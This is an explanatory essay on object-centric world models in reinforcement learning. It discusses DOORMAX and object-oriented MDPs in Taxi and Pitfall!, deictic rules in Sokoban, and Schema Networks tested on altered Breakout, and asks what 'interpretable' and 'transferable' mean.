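# Do object-centric states make learned world models more interpretable and transferable in reinforcement learning?

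## World models, objects, and what "interpretable" and "transferable" can mean

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes an environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what the environment will do next from its present state and an action. Researchers have represented that state as raw pixels, as a single vector of numbers, and as an object-centric state, which describes the environment as a set of separate items, each with its own attributes. Advocates of object-centric states hope that people will be able to understand the resulting models, and that what an agent learns with them will carry over to items and environments it has not encountered before. However, "interpretable" and "transferable" each cover several properties, and an experiment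 that establishes one of these often does not show whether the others hold.

### A small game and a model of it

In a simple hypothetical video game, the player walks a figure around a room eight squares wide and eight deep. The room holds a chest and five items: a key, a red potion, a blue potion, a candle and a scroll. Each item is either on the floor, in the figure's bag, in the chest, or used up. The player can pick an item up, put it in the chest, take it out again, and use it. Reading the scroll earns one point, and nothing else scores.

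Researchers usually describe such a game as a Markov decision process. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, R, T, p)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that step, and $p(s_0)$ is the distribution of starting states. "Markov" refers to a restriction on $T$, which depends only on the present state and action. How the red potion got into the bag makes no difference to what happens when the figure drinks it. The agent's task is to find a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total reward

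$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later points count for less. If the figure cannot see into the closed chest, the process is only partially observable, and the agent has to act on what it has observed so far.

The agent starts without $T$ or $R$. A model-free method goes straight from experience to behaviour: it learns a policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, and never predicts what the room will look like next. A model-based method learns an approximation of $T$, and usually of $R$ as well. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, give the compact form

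$$(\hat{s}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = f_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

with a state and an action going in, a predicted next state and reward coming out, and $\theta$ standing for the parameters that training adjusts.

Since a predicted state has the same form as a real one, the agent can feed it back into the model to produce an imagined sequence of events, called a rollout. The agent plans by comparing rollouts before it acts. Suppose the figure is standing on the scroll. The rollout for "pick up, read" ends in a predicted point and the rollout for "pick up, store in the chest" ends in none, so the agent picks up the scroll and reads it.

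The drawback is that errors accumulate. If each prediction is right 99 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent, a 50-step rollout is entirely right only about 60 per cent of the time. Zidan and colleagues add that a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that storing the scroll earns a point, the agent will learn to store it.

Experiments on object-centric models often use two agents as baselines, PPO and DreamerV3. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is model-free, so its trained policy maps each observation to an action without searching through possible futures. DreamerV3 is model-based. Its encoder compresses the observation into a latent state, a set of learned numbers. One part of this state carries memory forward, and another part is random and represents uncertainty. A second network predicts the next latent state, and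 the policy trains on rollouts inside the model. When trained on images, DreamerV3 is a scene-level world model, because its latent state has no separate parts for individual objects.

The choice of baseline matters because any world model might give an agent a lead over PPO, while a lead over DreamerV3 on images may come from labels that a programmer gave only to the object-centric agent.

### One moment, three descriptions

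Suppose the key is in the chest, the red potion and the candle are in the bag, and the blue potion and the scroll lie on the floor.

| Form of the state | What the agent has to work with |
|---|---|
| Pixels | A colour image of 64 × 64 points, or 12,288 numbers |
| One vector | 32 numbers: 0.41, −1.07, 0.03 and so on |
| Set of items | key: in chest; red potion: in bag; blue potion: on floor; candle: in bag; scroll: on floor |

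The sizes are realistic. Zidan and colleagues cite an influential early world model by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that compressed 64 × 64-pixel images into 32 numbers. None of those numbers has to represent the scroll. Moving the scroll into the bag might change one or all of them, and a person would have to experiment on the network to find out.

Anyone can read the set of items, but it leaves out a good deal, including where the figure stands. An agent with only this list cannot plan a walk to the scroll, so some other component has to do the walking. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) uses this kind of state, made up of items with attributes, and models how attributes change over periods longer than a single move.

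A function called the object mapping produces the list from the screen. It may be a hand-written program or a learned network. Learned mappings often output slots, a fixed number of vectors each meant to describe one object. Like the list, a state made of slots is divided into parts, but its parts have no names.

Both routes have drawbacks. In *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Glanois, Weng and colleagues (2021) count the need to design symbols by hand as a major weakness of the older object-based methods, which cope badly with changes of task and with noisy, realistic input. They consider extracting the symbols automatically to be a considerable challenge still. Zidan and colleagues point to two further limits of slots. The number of possible pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, and the approach assumes that the environment divides cleanly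 into objects. That assumption holds for potions and keys but is harder to satisfy with smoke or running water.

### The argument from counting

Five items with four possible conditions each give the room $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible states, not counting the figure's position. But there are only $5 \times 4 = 20$ pairs of an item and a condition. Most of the case for objects rests on the difference between these two numbers.

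The red potion is in the bag in 256 of the 1,024 states, since the other four items can be in any of $4^4$ arrangements. A learner that treats all states as unrelated has to try drinking the potion in each of those 256 states to know what happens. A learner with a separate rule for each item can try it once and record that drinking a red potion from the bag uses it up and changes nothing else. That rule then covers 255 states the learner has never seen. The gap widens quickly as items are added, with ten items giving 1,048,576 states but only 40 pairs.

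This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of modelling objects, since no serious scene-level model treats its states as unrelated. A neural network that has seen the potion drunk in fifty arrangements of the room will probably predict the fifty-first tolerably well, and only experiments can show how much worse it does than a model that represents items explicitly. Still, the argument gives the reason researchers usually offer for expecting a difference. *Dyn-O*, a paper on world models built from slots, gives better compositional generalisation (coping with new combinations of familiar parts) as a motive for modelling objects, and adds that most earlier tests used scenes of basic geometric shapes.

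The saving depends on how the items interact in the game. In a factored Markov decision process, the state splits into parts that mostly don't affect each other from one step to the next. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers can use factored processes to describe object-oriented environments, and expect methods that exploit this structure to generalise better. Suppose the figure could read the scroll only with the candle in the bag. The rule for the scroll would then have to cover 16 combinations of scroll and candle instead of four conditions of the scroll. Even if every pair of items could interact, ten pairs with 16 combinations each would make 160 cases, still far fewer than 1,024. But if the outcome depended on all five items at once, there would again be 1,024 cases, and dividing the state into items would save nothing.

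To generalize to items it has not handled, the learner also needs items of the same kind to behave alike. If one rule covers both potions, the 20 pairs shrink to 16, and a green potion that appears later requires no new learning. If the blue potion is poison, the shared rule is false. An agent that has learned from red potions will then drink the blue one just as readily, and may do worse than an agent that learned nothing beforehand. Whoever decides which items count as the same kind is therefore making a prediction about the environment, and the agent relies on that prediction.

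The training experience also has to vary the objects separately. If the candle and the scroll are always in the same place during training, no amount of experience will show the learner which of them matters. Kirk and colleagues make the general point that when two factors hardly vary separately in training, an agent cannot learn that they are independent, and every form of generalisation gets harder.

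### Kinds of transfer

Transfer experiments test an agent under conditions that differ from those it trained in. Kirk and colleagues formalise this difference using contexts. A context stays fixed while one game is played and determines which version of the game it is. The agent trains on one set of contexts, $C_{train}$, and is tested on another, $C_{test}$. In zero-shot transfer, it performs well on $C_{test}$ with no further training there. In few-shot transfer, it needs some further training, but much less than if it started from scratch. Transfer is negative when earlier training makes the agent learn more slowly or perform worse in the new setting than an agent without that training.

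What differs between the two sets matters more than how much. At least six sorts of difference appear in experiments with objects.

| What changes | In the example game | What an object-centric model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Size, with familiar types of item | A room of 20 × 20 squares | Rules about items and their relations, with no mention of particular squares |
| Appearance | The red potion turns purple | An object mapping that still recognises it |
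| Combinations or numbers | Three red potions, or an arrangement absent from training | Rules that apply item by item, and a state with room for more items |
| Item types | A rope | Behaviour in common with a familiar type, or fresh experience |
| Dynamics | Potions now break when the figure picks them up | A way to find the outdated rule and replace it |
| Goal | A point for filling the chest | A planner, since the old rules still hold |

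The counting argument applies most directly to combinations. Kirk and colleagues, borrowing terms from research on language, distinguish systematicity, which means recombining known parts, from productivity, which means handling more parts than training contained. In their example, a block-stacking agent must build new arrangements (systematicity) or taller stacks (productivity). Productivity depends on the format of the state as well as on the rules. A vector with twenty entries, one for each pairing of five items with four conditions, has no place for a sixth item, however good the rules are. Glanois and colleagues raise the same objection to older symbolic descriptions that fix the number of objects in advance.

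When only the appearance of objects changes, transfer depends almost entirely on the object mapping. A rule learned for red potions still holds when the potion is purple, but it can't be applied if the mapping no longer detects a potion. Experiments in which the list of objects is supplied by hand don't test for this problem.

It is doubtful that object-centric states explain transfer to new goals, because any accurate world model, whether object-centric or scene-level, can support planning towards a new reward. Zidan and colleagues treat this as an advantage of world models in general over model-free policies, which are tied more closely to the reward they were trained on. To show that objects help with new goals, an experiment has to compare an object-centric world model with a scene-level one, not just with a model-free method such as PPO.

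The standard tests cover these cases unevenly. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state, 29 vary what the agent sees, 20 vary the reward and 19 vary the dynamics. One environment varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Twenty-one environments generate at least some levels from a random seed, and a seed can alter several things at once. A good score on unseen seeds is evidence of some transfer, but it is hard to tell from the score whether the agent coped with a new layout, new colours or both.

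### Why learning fast is not transfer

Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given performance in the environment it trains in. Papers on object-centric agents often report it alongside transfer, and the two are easy to confuse. If an object-centric agent mastered the potion room in 10,000 moves where PPO needed a million, that would be a real advantage, but the agent could still fail completely in the room next door, where it hasn't been tested.

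Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the average return in training contexts minus the average return in test contexts. If the two sets are identical, the gap is zero for every agent, including one that has memorised a single sequence of moves. (A gap of zero is no proof of skill even when the sets differ, since an agent that acts at random is equally bad in both. They recommend looking first at the test performance itself.)

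By itself, the counting argument is only about sample efficiency. The 255 unseen states that the potion rule covers all belong to the same game, with the same items and physics. If the argument is right, learning in that game should be faster, and faster learning confirms the argument to that extent. Transfer to a green potion, or to a room where potions break, requires the additional premise about items of the same kind.

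Few-shot tests can also confuse transfer with fast learning. An object-centric agent may learn a second room quickly because it uses what it learned in the first, or because it learns every room quickly. Both can produce the same learning curve, so the test needs a control in which an identical agent learns the second room from scratch.

### What a person can read

Interpretability has no settled vocabulary either. Glanois and colleagues use "interpretable" only for models that people can understand directly, and "explainable" for black boxes that someone explains afterwards. The claim about object-centric world models is mostly that they are interpretable in this sense. Glanois and colleagues also distinguish between interpretable inputs, interpretable models of transitions and rewards, and interpretable decision-making, and an agent can have one of these without the others.

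In the weakest sense, a state is interpretable if its parts have names, as in "scroll: on floor", unlike the eleventh number in a vector of 32. Named inputs let a person see what a prediction is about, but they reveal little about how the model made it, because the model can still be a network with millions of parameters that maps one list of items to the next. The list can also be wrong without looking wrong, for example if the object mapping mistakes the candle for the scroll.

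A stronger sense of interpretability is that people can read the transition rules themselves. For example, a rule might say that drinking a red potion from the bag uses it up, which a person can check against the game. Drawing on the wider literature, Glanois and colleagues call a model decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations makes intuitive sense, and simulatable if a human could work through it. Simulatability depends heavily on size. Glanois and colleagues point out that a very deep decision tree may be too complex for anyone to follow, while a neural network with a handful of units may be simple enough. Similarly, people could easily follow twenty rules about potions and keys, but with twenty thousand they could read individual rules without being able to follow the whole set.

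The most demanding sense of "interpretable" requires that a reader can use what they understand. The survey *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes using "interpretability" for explanations that non-experts understand well enough, ultimately, to predict a model's behaviour. One can also require that readers be able to correct the model, so that someone who finds a false rule about the blue potion can delete it and see the agent stop drinking poison. Readable rules help with this, but they may not be enough. A person who has learned all the rules of the room knows that drinking a potion uses it up, but still can't tell whether the agent will drink it, because that depends on the reward and on how the agent chooses. A patient reader can work out the answer if the agent plans with the readable rules towards a known goal, but has to guess if the agent's policy is a neural network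 trained inside the readable model.

Only a study with people can show that a model is interpretable in this last sense, and such studies are scarce. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) places object-oriented and relational methods in a category called "human-readable MDP", meaning that a person can understand at least part of the decision process. Seven of the 13 relational works in that category were not designed to provide explanations, and the survey includes them because of the form of their states and rules. Of the 238 papers surveyed across the whole field, only 55 include a user study.

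## Hand-specified objects in the Taxi game: object-oriented Markov decision processes

Taxi is a small game long used to test reinforcement-learning methods. A taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four marked squares and drops the passenger off at a destination, also one of the four. It can move north, south, east or west, but walls block some moves. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) used Taxi to introduce the object-oriented Markov decision process, or OO-MDP. A programmer specifies the objects and the ways they can touch or overlap, and the agent learns what each action does. The learned rules refer to walls rather than particular squares, so what the agent learns at one wall applies at all the others.

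### Classes, relations and effects

An OO-MDP starts from a set of classes, each with its own attributes. Taxi has four. The classes Taxi, Passenger and Destination have coordinates $x$ and $y$, Passenger also has a true-or-false attribute called in-taxi, and Wall has a position. The 5 × 5 game contains one taxi, one passenger, one destination and 26 walls. The state of an object is the list of its attribute values, and the state of the game is all of these lists together:

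$$s = \bigcup_{i} o_i.\text{state}$$

This is much like the list of potions and keys, with positions and relations added. A relation is a function $r : C_i \times C_j \to \{\text{true}, \text{false}\}$ that takes an object from each of two classes. Diuk and colleagues wrote five relations for Taxi. The relation touchN(taxi, wall) is true when a wall lies directly north of the taxi, and three matching relations cover south, east and west. The fifth, on(taxi, passenger), is true when the two share a square.

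An effect is a single operation on a single attribute, such as adding 1 to the taxi's $y$ coordinate or setting in-taxi to true. A condition is the set of facts that must hold for an action to have that effect. If touchN(taxi, wall) is false, the action North adds 1 to $y$, and if it is true, the taxi stays put. Both rules refer to the classes Taxi and Wall rather than to individual walls, so they cover the action North for all 26 walls, whereas a table would need an entry for each square.

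### Finding out what doesn't matter

The agent is given the relations in advance but has to learn which ones matter for each action. The learning algorithm, DOORMAX (Deterministic Object-Oriented Rmax), does this by elimination.

DOORMAX describes each situation by the answers to seven yes-or-no questions, which Diuk and colleagues call terms, and writes the answers as a string of ones and zeros. Suppose the taxi is in the top row at (2, 4) with the passenger aboard, and has walls to its north and west. The string is 1001001. The agent chooses East and the taxi moves to (3, 4), where there is no wall to the west, so the string becomes 1000001. The agent chooses East again, and the taxi moves one more square. East has now had the same effect in two situations, so DOORMAX combines their strings, keeping each character that matches and replacing each one that differs with a star.

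| Term | At (2, 4) | At (3, 4) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall to the north | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall to the south | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall to the east | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wall to the west | 1 | 0 | * |
| On the passenger's square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On the destination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger in taxi | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The result is 100\*001. The star means that a wall to the west doesn't affect whether the taxi can drive east, since the taxi drove east both with and without one.

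The rule is still too narrow, because it covers only taxis with a passenger aboard and a wall to the north. Suppose the empty taxi later drives east from the middle of the grid, with no walls around it. This situation is encoded as 0000000, and combining it with 100\*001 gives \*00\*00\*. After a few more varied moves, only the third character stays fixed, giving \*\*0\*\*\*\*. The agent has then learned that the taxi can drive east whenever there is no wall to the east.

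DOORMAX also has to work out what the effect was. If it sees $x$ go from 2 to 3 once, it can't tell whether the action added 1 or set $x$ to 3, so it keeps both types of effect as candidates. If East takes the taxi from column 1 to column 2, and later from column 2 to column 3 with the same seven answers, then "set to 2" and "set to 3" would have to follow from the same condition. So DOORMAX discards the "set to" type for that action and attribute and keeps "add 1".

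DOORMAX handles failures more crudely. When an action changes nothing, it stores the whole string as a known failure and doesn't generalise from it. It may therefore have to hit an eastern wall once with a passenger and once without. With the third character fixed at 1, the other six can take 64 combinations, although many of them never occur in a given grid.

DOORMAX decides where to go using a technique from Rmax, an older family of algorithms. Wherever the model can't yet predict what an action will do, the agent assumes the action will lead to the highest possible reward. It therefore heads for situations where it can't predict the outcome, and stops once it has learned what happens there or found a better plan elsewhere.

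### The learning bound

Diuk and colleagues prove a limit on how often DOORMAX can be caught without a prediction. For one action, one attribute and one type of effect, the limit is

$$O(nk + k + 1),$$

where $n$ is the number of terms and $k$ is the largest number of different effects the action can have on the attribute. The proof is a matter of counting. The agent can see an effect for the first time at most $k$ times. It can discover at most once that there are more than $k$ effects, in which case it has the wrong type and discards it. Every other surprise turns at least one character into a star, and since there are $k$ conditions of $n$ characters each and a star never turns back, that can happen at most $nk$ times.

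For driving east in Taxi, $n = 7$ and $k = 1$, so the count is nine. With $h$ candidate types of effect, the bound becomes $O(h(nk + k + 1) + (h - 1))$, which gives a count of 19 for the two types used here. Neither formula includes the number of grid squares.

The proof counts only the steps on which something changed, though, and not failures such as bumping into a wall. In the worst case, the agent could fail an exponential number of times before seeing the effect it needed. A variant of a different algorithm, SLF-Rmax, has a bound that includes failures, $O(n^M)$, where $M$ is the largest number of terms in any condition. Diuk and colleagues argue from experiments that DOORMAX is nonetheless faster in many domains.

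DOORMAX also assumes that the game is deterministic, that each action changes a given attribute in only one type of way, and that the agent can work out the effect from the attribute's values before and after. Perhaps the most restrictive assumption is that each effect has a single condition, with no alternatives. For example, a taxi might be able to drive north if the road is dry or if the taxi has snow chains. After observing it drive on a dry road without chains and on an icy road with them, DOORMAX would replace both the road and chain values with stars, and so predict that a taxi without chains can drive on ice. It would correct this prediction only for the exact situations in which the taxi then got stuck.

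### Taxi on two grids

The experiment compared DOORMAX with Factored-Rmax, which describes the state with variables instead of objects: the taxi's $x$, its $y$, whether the passenger is aboard, and whether the taxi is at the destination. Diuk and colleagues gave Factored-Rmax a diagram of which variables depend on which, so it also started with some prior knowledge of the game. Both algorithms learn a world model and explore in the same optimistic way, so the comparison is mainly between their descriptions of the state.

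Both algorithms played the original game and a 10 × 10 version with different walls and eight marked squares instead of four. After each episode, the experimenters tested the agent from six fixed starting situations and recorded how many steps it had taken before its policy was optimal in all six. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 500 | 7,200 | 14.40 |
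| Factored-Rmax, steps to learn | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.85 |
| DOORMAX, steps to learn | 529 | 821 | 1.55 |
| Factored-Rmax, time per step | 43.59 ms | 306.71 ms | 7.03 |
| DOORMAX, time per step | 13.88 ms | 293.72 ms | 21.16 |

DOORMAX needed about a third as much experience as Factored-Rmax on the small grid and about 1/24 as much on the large one. DOORMAX treats all walls alike, so it can apply what it has learned about one wall to the next. Factored-Rmax has to learn the effect of North separately for each value of $y$, which means 5 cases on the small grid and 10 on the large one. For East and West it has to learn 25 or 100 cases, because whether a wall is in the way depends on both coordinates.

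The saving is in experience and not in computation per step, where DOORMAX's cost grew faster than its rival's and nearly caught up with it. (Multiplying steps by time, it still finished the large grid in about four minutes, against more than an hour and a half.)

Each agent learned each grid from scratch, so these numbers measure sample efficiency rather than transfer from a small grid to a large one. That efficiency holds up well as the game grows. Rules learned on the 5 × 5 grid would probably have worked at once on the 10 × 10 grid, because the seven terms are the same and the game works the same way in both. If so, most of the 821 steps were spent relearning what an agent from the small grid would already have known.

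### Rules from a video game

Diuk and colleagues also tried DOORMAX on *Pitfall!*, a 1982 Atari game in which a man runs and jumps through screens full of holes, logs and crocodiles. The task was to cross the first screen from left to right in as few actions as possible. On every frame, a program identified objects by their clusters of colour and sent their locations to the learner. There were six object classes (Man, Hole, Ladder, Log, Wall and Tree), and the agent had seven actions, each triggering a fixed sequence of joystick commands.

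The agent took 494 actions, or 4,810 frames, to learn an optimal policy, and explored the area below the ground while learning. After a restart, it jumped the hole and the log and left the screen in 94 actions. There was only one run because the game always starts in the same place and has no randomness. The experiment shows that the method can handle a commercial game, given a detector, but it had no competing algorithm for comparison and no second screen on which to test transfer.

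Its more lasting interest is that the model is legible. These are some of the rules the agent learned:

| Action | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| WalkRight | direction = L | direction becomes R; $x$ increases by 8 |
| WalkRight | touchE(Man, Wall) | none |
| JumpRight | direction = R | $x$ increases by 214 |
| Up | on(Man, Ladder) | $y$ increases by 8 |

Both the transition rules and the names of the inputs are readable here. Anyone who has seen the game can check that the man climbs when he is on a ladder and stops when he reaches a wall. A reader can also spot questionable rules, such as the jump rule, which moves the man 214 points to the right whenever he is facing right and doesn't mention what he might hit. That may be adequate on the first screen, where the agent learned it, but a reader would want to check it before relying on it on a screen with a wall in the middle. If a neural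 network had learned the same behavior, there would be no written rule to inspect.

Diuk and colleagues presented the rules to illustrate what DOORMAX learns, but didn't test whether people could use them to predict the agent's behaviour.

### Which passenger, and which box?

The seven terms work in Taxi partly because there is only one taxi and one passenger. In this propositional form, each term is a single true-or-false statement about the whole scene. With two passengers, on(taxi, passenger) can only mean that the taxi is on the same square as some passenger, so the pickup rule can't specify whose in-taxi attribute should change. A programmer could write separate terms for passenger 1 and passenger 2, but the strings would get longer with every passenger, and the agent would have to learn about a third passenger from scratch.

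The difficulty is sharper in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a person pushes boxes around a warehouse. A push fails if there is a wall on the far side of the box. Take two terms, "there is a box directly east of the person" and "there is a wall directly east of a box", and two situations in which the person pushes east.

| Situation | Both terms true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person is beside box A, which has open floor beyond it. Box B stands against a wall elsewhere. | Yes | Box A moves |
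| The person is beside box B, which stands against the wall. Box A is in the open elsewhere. | Yes | Nothing moves |

The descriptions are identical and the outcomes differ, so no rule in these terms can be right, however much the agent practises.

*Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) removes the ambiguity by describing everything relative to one target object. In linguistics, "deictic" describes expressions such as "this" and "here", whose meaning depends on a point of reference. The model predicts what will happen to a box from whether the person is directly west of that box and whether a wall is directly east of it. In the first situation, the person is directly west of box A and there is no wall directly east of it, so A moves. In the second, the person is directly west of box B but there is a wall directly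 east of it, so B stays where it is. The same two conditions apply to every box, so adding boxes requires no new terms or rules.

Marom and Rosman adapted DOORMAX to this form, proved an efficient learning bound for it, and reported zero-shot transfer of transition dynamics in both games. In Taxi, the learned rules transferred to different numbers of passengers. In Sokoban, a model trained on a grid of one size transferred to a larger grid. The 2008 experiment did not test this kind of transfer. Neither the Taxi nor the Sokoban test included new types of object.

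However, the transfer result concerns the model's ability to predict, which doesn't guarantee good performance. One of the paper's referees, whose report the conference published (NIPS, 2018), called the Sokoban result impressive but complained that the paper doesn't show how well an agent plans with the transferred model. The complaint has some force because planning in Sokoban requires a hard search even with a perfect model, and a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The referee also asked how an ordinary model-based method would have done in Taxi.

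Another referee's main objection was that the idea isn't new. A relational Markov decision process also describes the environment by types of object, their properties and the relations between them, and Kirk and colleagues class OO-MDPs as a simpler form of it that is more promising for learning because it is less constrained. The referee could not see how the deictic version differed. After the authors replied, the referee accepted that it fell between propositional and fully relational descriptions and raised the score, but still recommended rejection, arguing that neural networks such as Interaction Networks already learned relations between pairs of objects. A more favourable referee thought this intermediate position was the contribution. Propositional rules break down when the number of objects changes, fully relational ones are hard to learn, and deictic rules avoid much of both problems.

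Deictic descriptions have a longer history. *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (2011) uses them in rules for a robot that stacks blocks, with phrases such as "the block on top of the block I touched". In its example rules, picking up a block succeeds 70 per cent of the time if the block is on another block and 80 per cent if it is on the table, whereas DOORMAX can't handle chance. Deictic descriptions don't always help. *Learning with Deictic Representation* (2002) compared two forms of them with a plain propositional description in a simple world of blocks, and the deictic forms made learning worse. So the success in Taxi and Sokoban probably owes a good deal to the rule learner and the information it started with.

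### What the programmer had to know

The agents started with a lot of information. For Taxi, a person wrote down the classes and their attributes, assigned each object to a class, defined the relations, chose the seven terms, listed the possible types of effect and set the limit $k$. *Pitfall!* also needed the colour-based detector, the joystick sequences and a set of diagonal relations, which Diuk and colleagues added so that the model could capture the man stepping on and off ladders. Marom and Rosman's agent also received the full state and the class of every object. The agents themselves learned which of the supplied terms matter for each action and what the action then does.

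The programmer therefore supplied much of the generalisation before learning began. Writing touchN(taxi, wall) assumes that a wall's location is irrelevant and that all walls behave alike, both of which are true in Taxi. But suppose one of the 26 walls were a gate that opened when the taxi drove at it. An agent that had bumped into an ordinary wall under the same seven answers would have recorded those answers as a failure, so it would predict that nothing happens at the gate and have no reason to try it. The more favourable NIPS referee had this kind of problem in mind when writing that OO-MDPs need far too much prior knowledge and "do not fail gracefully" when their assumptions are false.

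Diuk and colleagues hoped that later algorithms would learn the classes and object definitions automatically. Someone also has to specify the relations, which means guessing which kinds of contact will matter before the agent has played. GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus instead represent states as items and attributes, without hand-written relations.

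## Learned rules in Breakout and Minecraft: Schema Networks and planning operators

DOORMAX needs a programmer to specify every relation that might matter, and it allows only one condition for each effect. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that learns which nearby things matter and can store several causes of the same event. *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) describes an agent that sorts objects into types by how its actions affect them. Both papers report transfer to rearranged versions of a game, but in both, the researchers separated the scene into parts before learning began.

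### Several causes for one event

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up at rows of bricks. The player scores points when the ball hits and destroys a brick, and has to keep the ball from falling past the paddle.

A Schema Network describes the screen as a list of entities, each with the same set of true-or-false attributes. A schema is a rule that predicts one attribute of one entity at the next time step. Its conditions are facts about the entity and its neighbours, sometimes along with an action, and it makes its prediction only when all of them hold.

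Kansky and colleagues print none of the schemas their model learned, but one for a ball bouncing off the paddle could look like this, with $y$ increasing upwards:

$$\text{ball}_{t+1}(x+1,\,y+1) = \text{AND}\big(\text{ball}_{t}(x,\,y),\ \text{ball}_{t-1}(x-1,\,y+1),\ \text{paddle}_{t}(x,\,y-1)\big)$$

If the ball has just moved down and to the right, and part of the paddle is directly below it, the ball will move up and to the right. The rule includes the ball's previous position because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is travelling. This two-frame form follows *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov, 2020), which extended Schema Networks. Since $x$ and $y$ can be any position, one schema covers bounces all along the bottom of the screen. It contains no action because the ball bounces whatever the player does, but a schema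 for moving the paddle would need one.

The ball might also move up and to the right because it has bounced off the left wall, or because it was already going that way. Each of these causes gets its own schema, and the model joins them with a logical OR:

$$\text{attribute at } t+1 = \text{OR}(\phi^1, \ldots, \phi^Q, \Lambda)$$

Here $\phi^1$ to $\phi^Q$ are the schemas that predict the attribute. The last term, $\Lambda$, applies to positions and keeps an entity in place if no schema moves it. Using the OR, a Schema Network could learn one schema for taxis on dry roads and another for taxis with snow chains, the case that DOORMAX couldn't handle.

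### Learning the schemas

The learner turns its experience into rows of ones and zeros. Each row $x_n$ records the attributes of one entity and its neighbours at one time step, and $y_n$ records whether the attribute to be predicted was true at the next time step. A schema is a vector $w$ with a 1 for each fact it requires. The product $(1 - x_n) \cdot w$ is the number of required facts missing from row $n$, so the schema fires when it is zero.

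Finding the best set of schemas is too hard to do exactly, so Kansky and colleagues build the set one schema at a time. The algorithm picks an event that no existing schema predicts, puts it in a set called "solved", and looks for the $w$ that solves

$$\min_{w} \sum_{n:\,y_n=1} (1-x_n)\cdot w$$

subject to

$$(1-x_n)\cdot w \ge 1 \ \text{ if } y_n = 0, \qquad (1-x_n)\cdot w = 0 \ \text{ if } n \in \text{solved}.$$

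The first constraint prevents false alarms by ensuring that at least one required fact is missing wherever the event did not happen. The second makes the schema predict the chosen event. Minimising the sum favours schemas that also predict other occurrences of the event. The algorithm then removes as many required facts as it can without causing a false alarm or losing an event that the schema already predicts.

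This method produces short rules, but it keeps a condition only if some training example would cause a false alarm without it. It can therefore drop a real condition that training never tested. Because it allows no false alarms, the method is also unsuitable for games with chance, where the same situation can have more than one outcome. Kansky and colleagues removed contradictory examples from their data before learning.

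### Planning back from a reward

The agent plans in two passes. It first runs the schemas forward over a fixed number of steps to find rewards that might be reachable. This pass is too optimistic because it may, for example, count a reward that would need the paddle to be in two places at once. The agent then takes the earliest reward it has found and works backwards to find the moves that would produce it. In Breakout, the ball must hit a brick to score, so the paddle must be under the ball to bounce it towards the brick. If two requirements conflict, the agent searches for another route, and if there is none, it tries the next reward. It also tries to rule out as many penalties as it can before it acts.

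This search fails if the next reward is too far away. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found that their agent sometimes failed to finish a Breakout screen because, once it had cleared a channel through the bricks to the top wall, the next reward lay beyond its planning range.

### Altered Breakout

Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a model-free method that pools the experience of several copies of the agent playing at once. They trained Schema Networks for 100,000 frames on a smaller game called Mini Breakout, and A3C for 200,000 frames on the standard game. Neither method was trained further before being tested on the altered versions of the game. One version of A3C received only the image, and another also received information about the entities.

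| Test | What changed | A3C, image only | A3C, image and entities | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing for A3C; full-size game for Schema Networks | not reported | not reported | 36.33 ± 6.17 |
| Offset paddle | Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 ± 20.05 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 41.42 ± 6.29 |
| Middle wall | A wall in the middle of the screen, which the agent must aim around | 9.55 ± 17.44 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 35.22 ± 12.23 |
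| Random target | One group of bricks, which reappears elsewhere when hit | 6.83 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 21.38 ± 5.02 |
| Juggling | No bricks and three balls to keep in play | −39.35 ± 14.57 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −0.11 ± 0.34 |

The Schema Networks scores are averages over five training runs, while the A3C scores average only the best two of five, which favours A3C. Schema Networks still scored much higher on every test, and in the juggling test they hardly ever dropped a ball.

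A fifth alteration tested whether the agents had learned what causes a reward. In training, six colours of brick added a point to the score, two colours subtracted one, and the colours were mixed at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other. After 200,000 frames of training for both methods, Schema Networks scored 5.77 ± 4.30, A3C with entities 1.55 ± 6.41 and A3C with the image alone −3.80 ± 7.55. This is weaker evidence than the other four tests. An earlier draft of *Schema Networks* gave 6.34 for Schema Networks, 5.95 for A3C with the image alone and −1.75 for A3C with entities. The image-only score changed by nearly ten points between drafts, so it doesn't show much about what A3C can learn.

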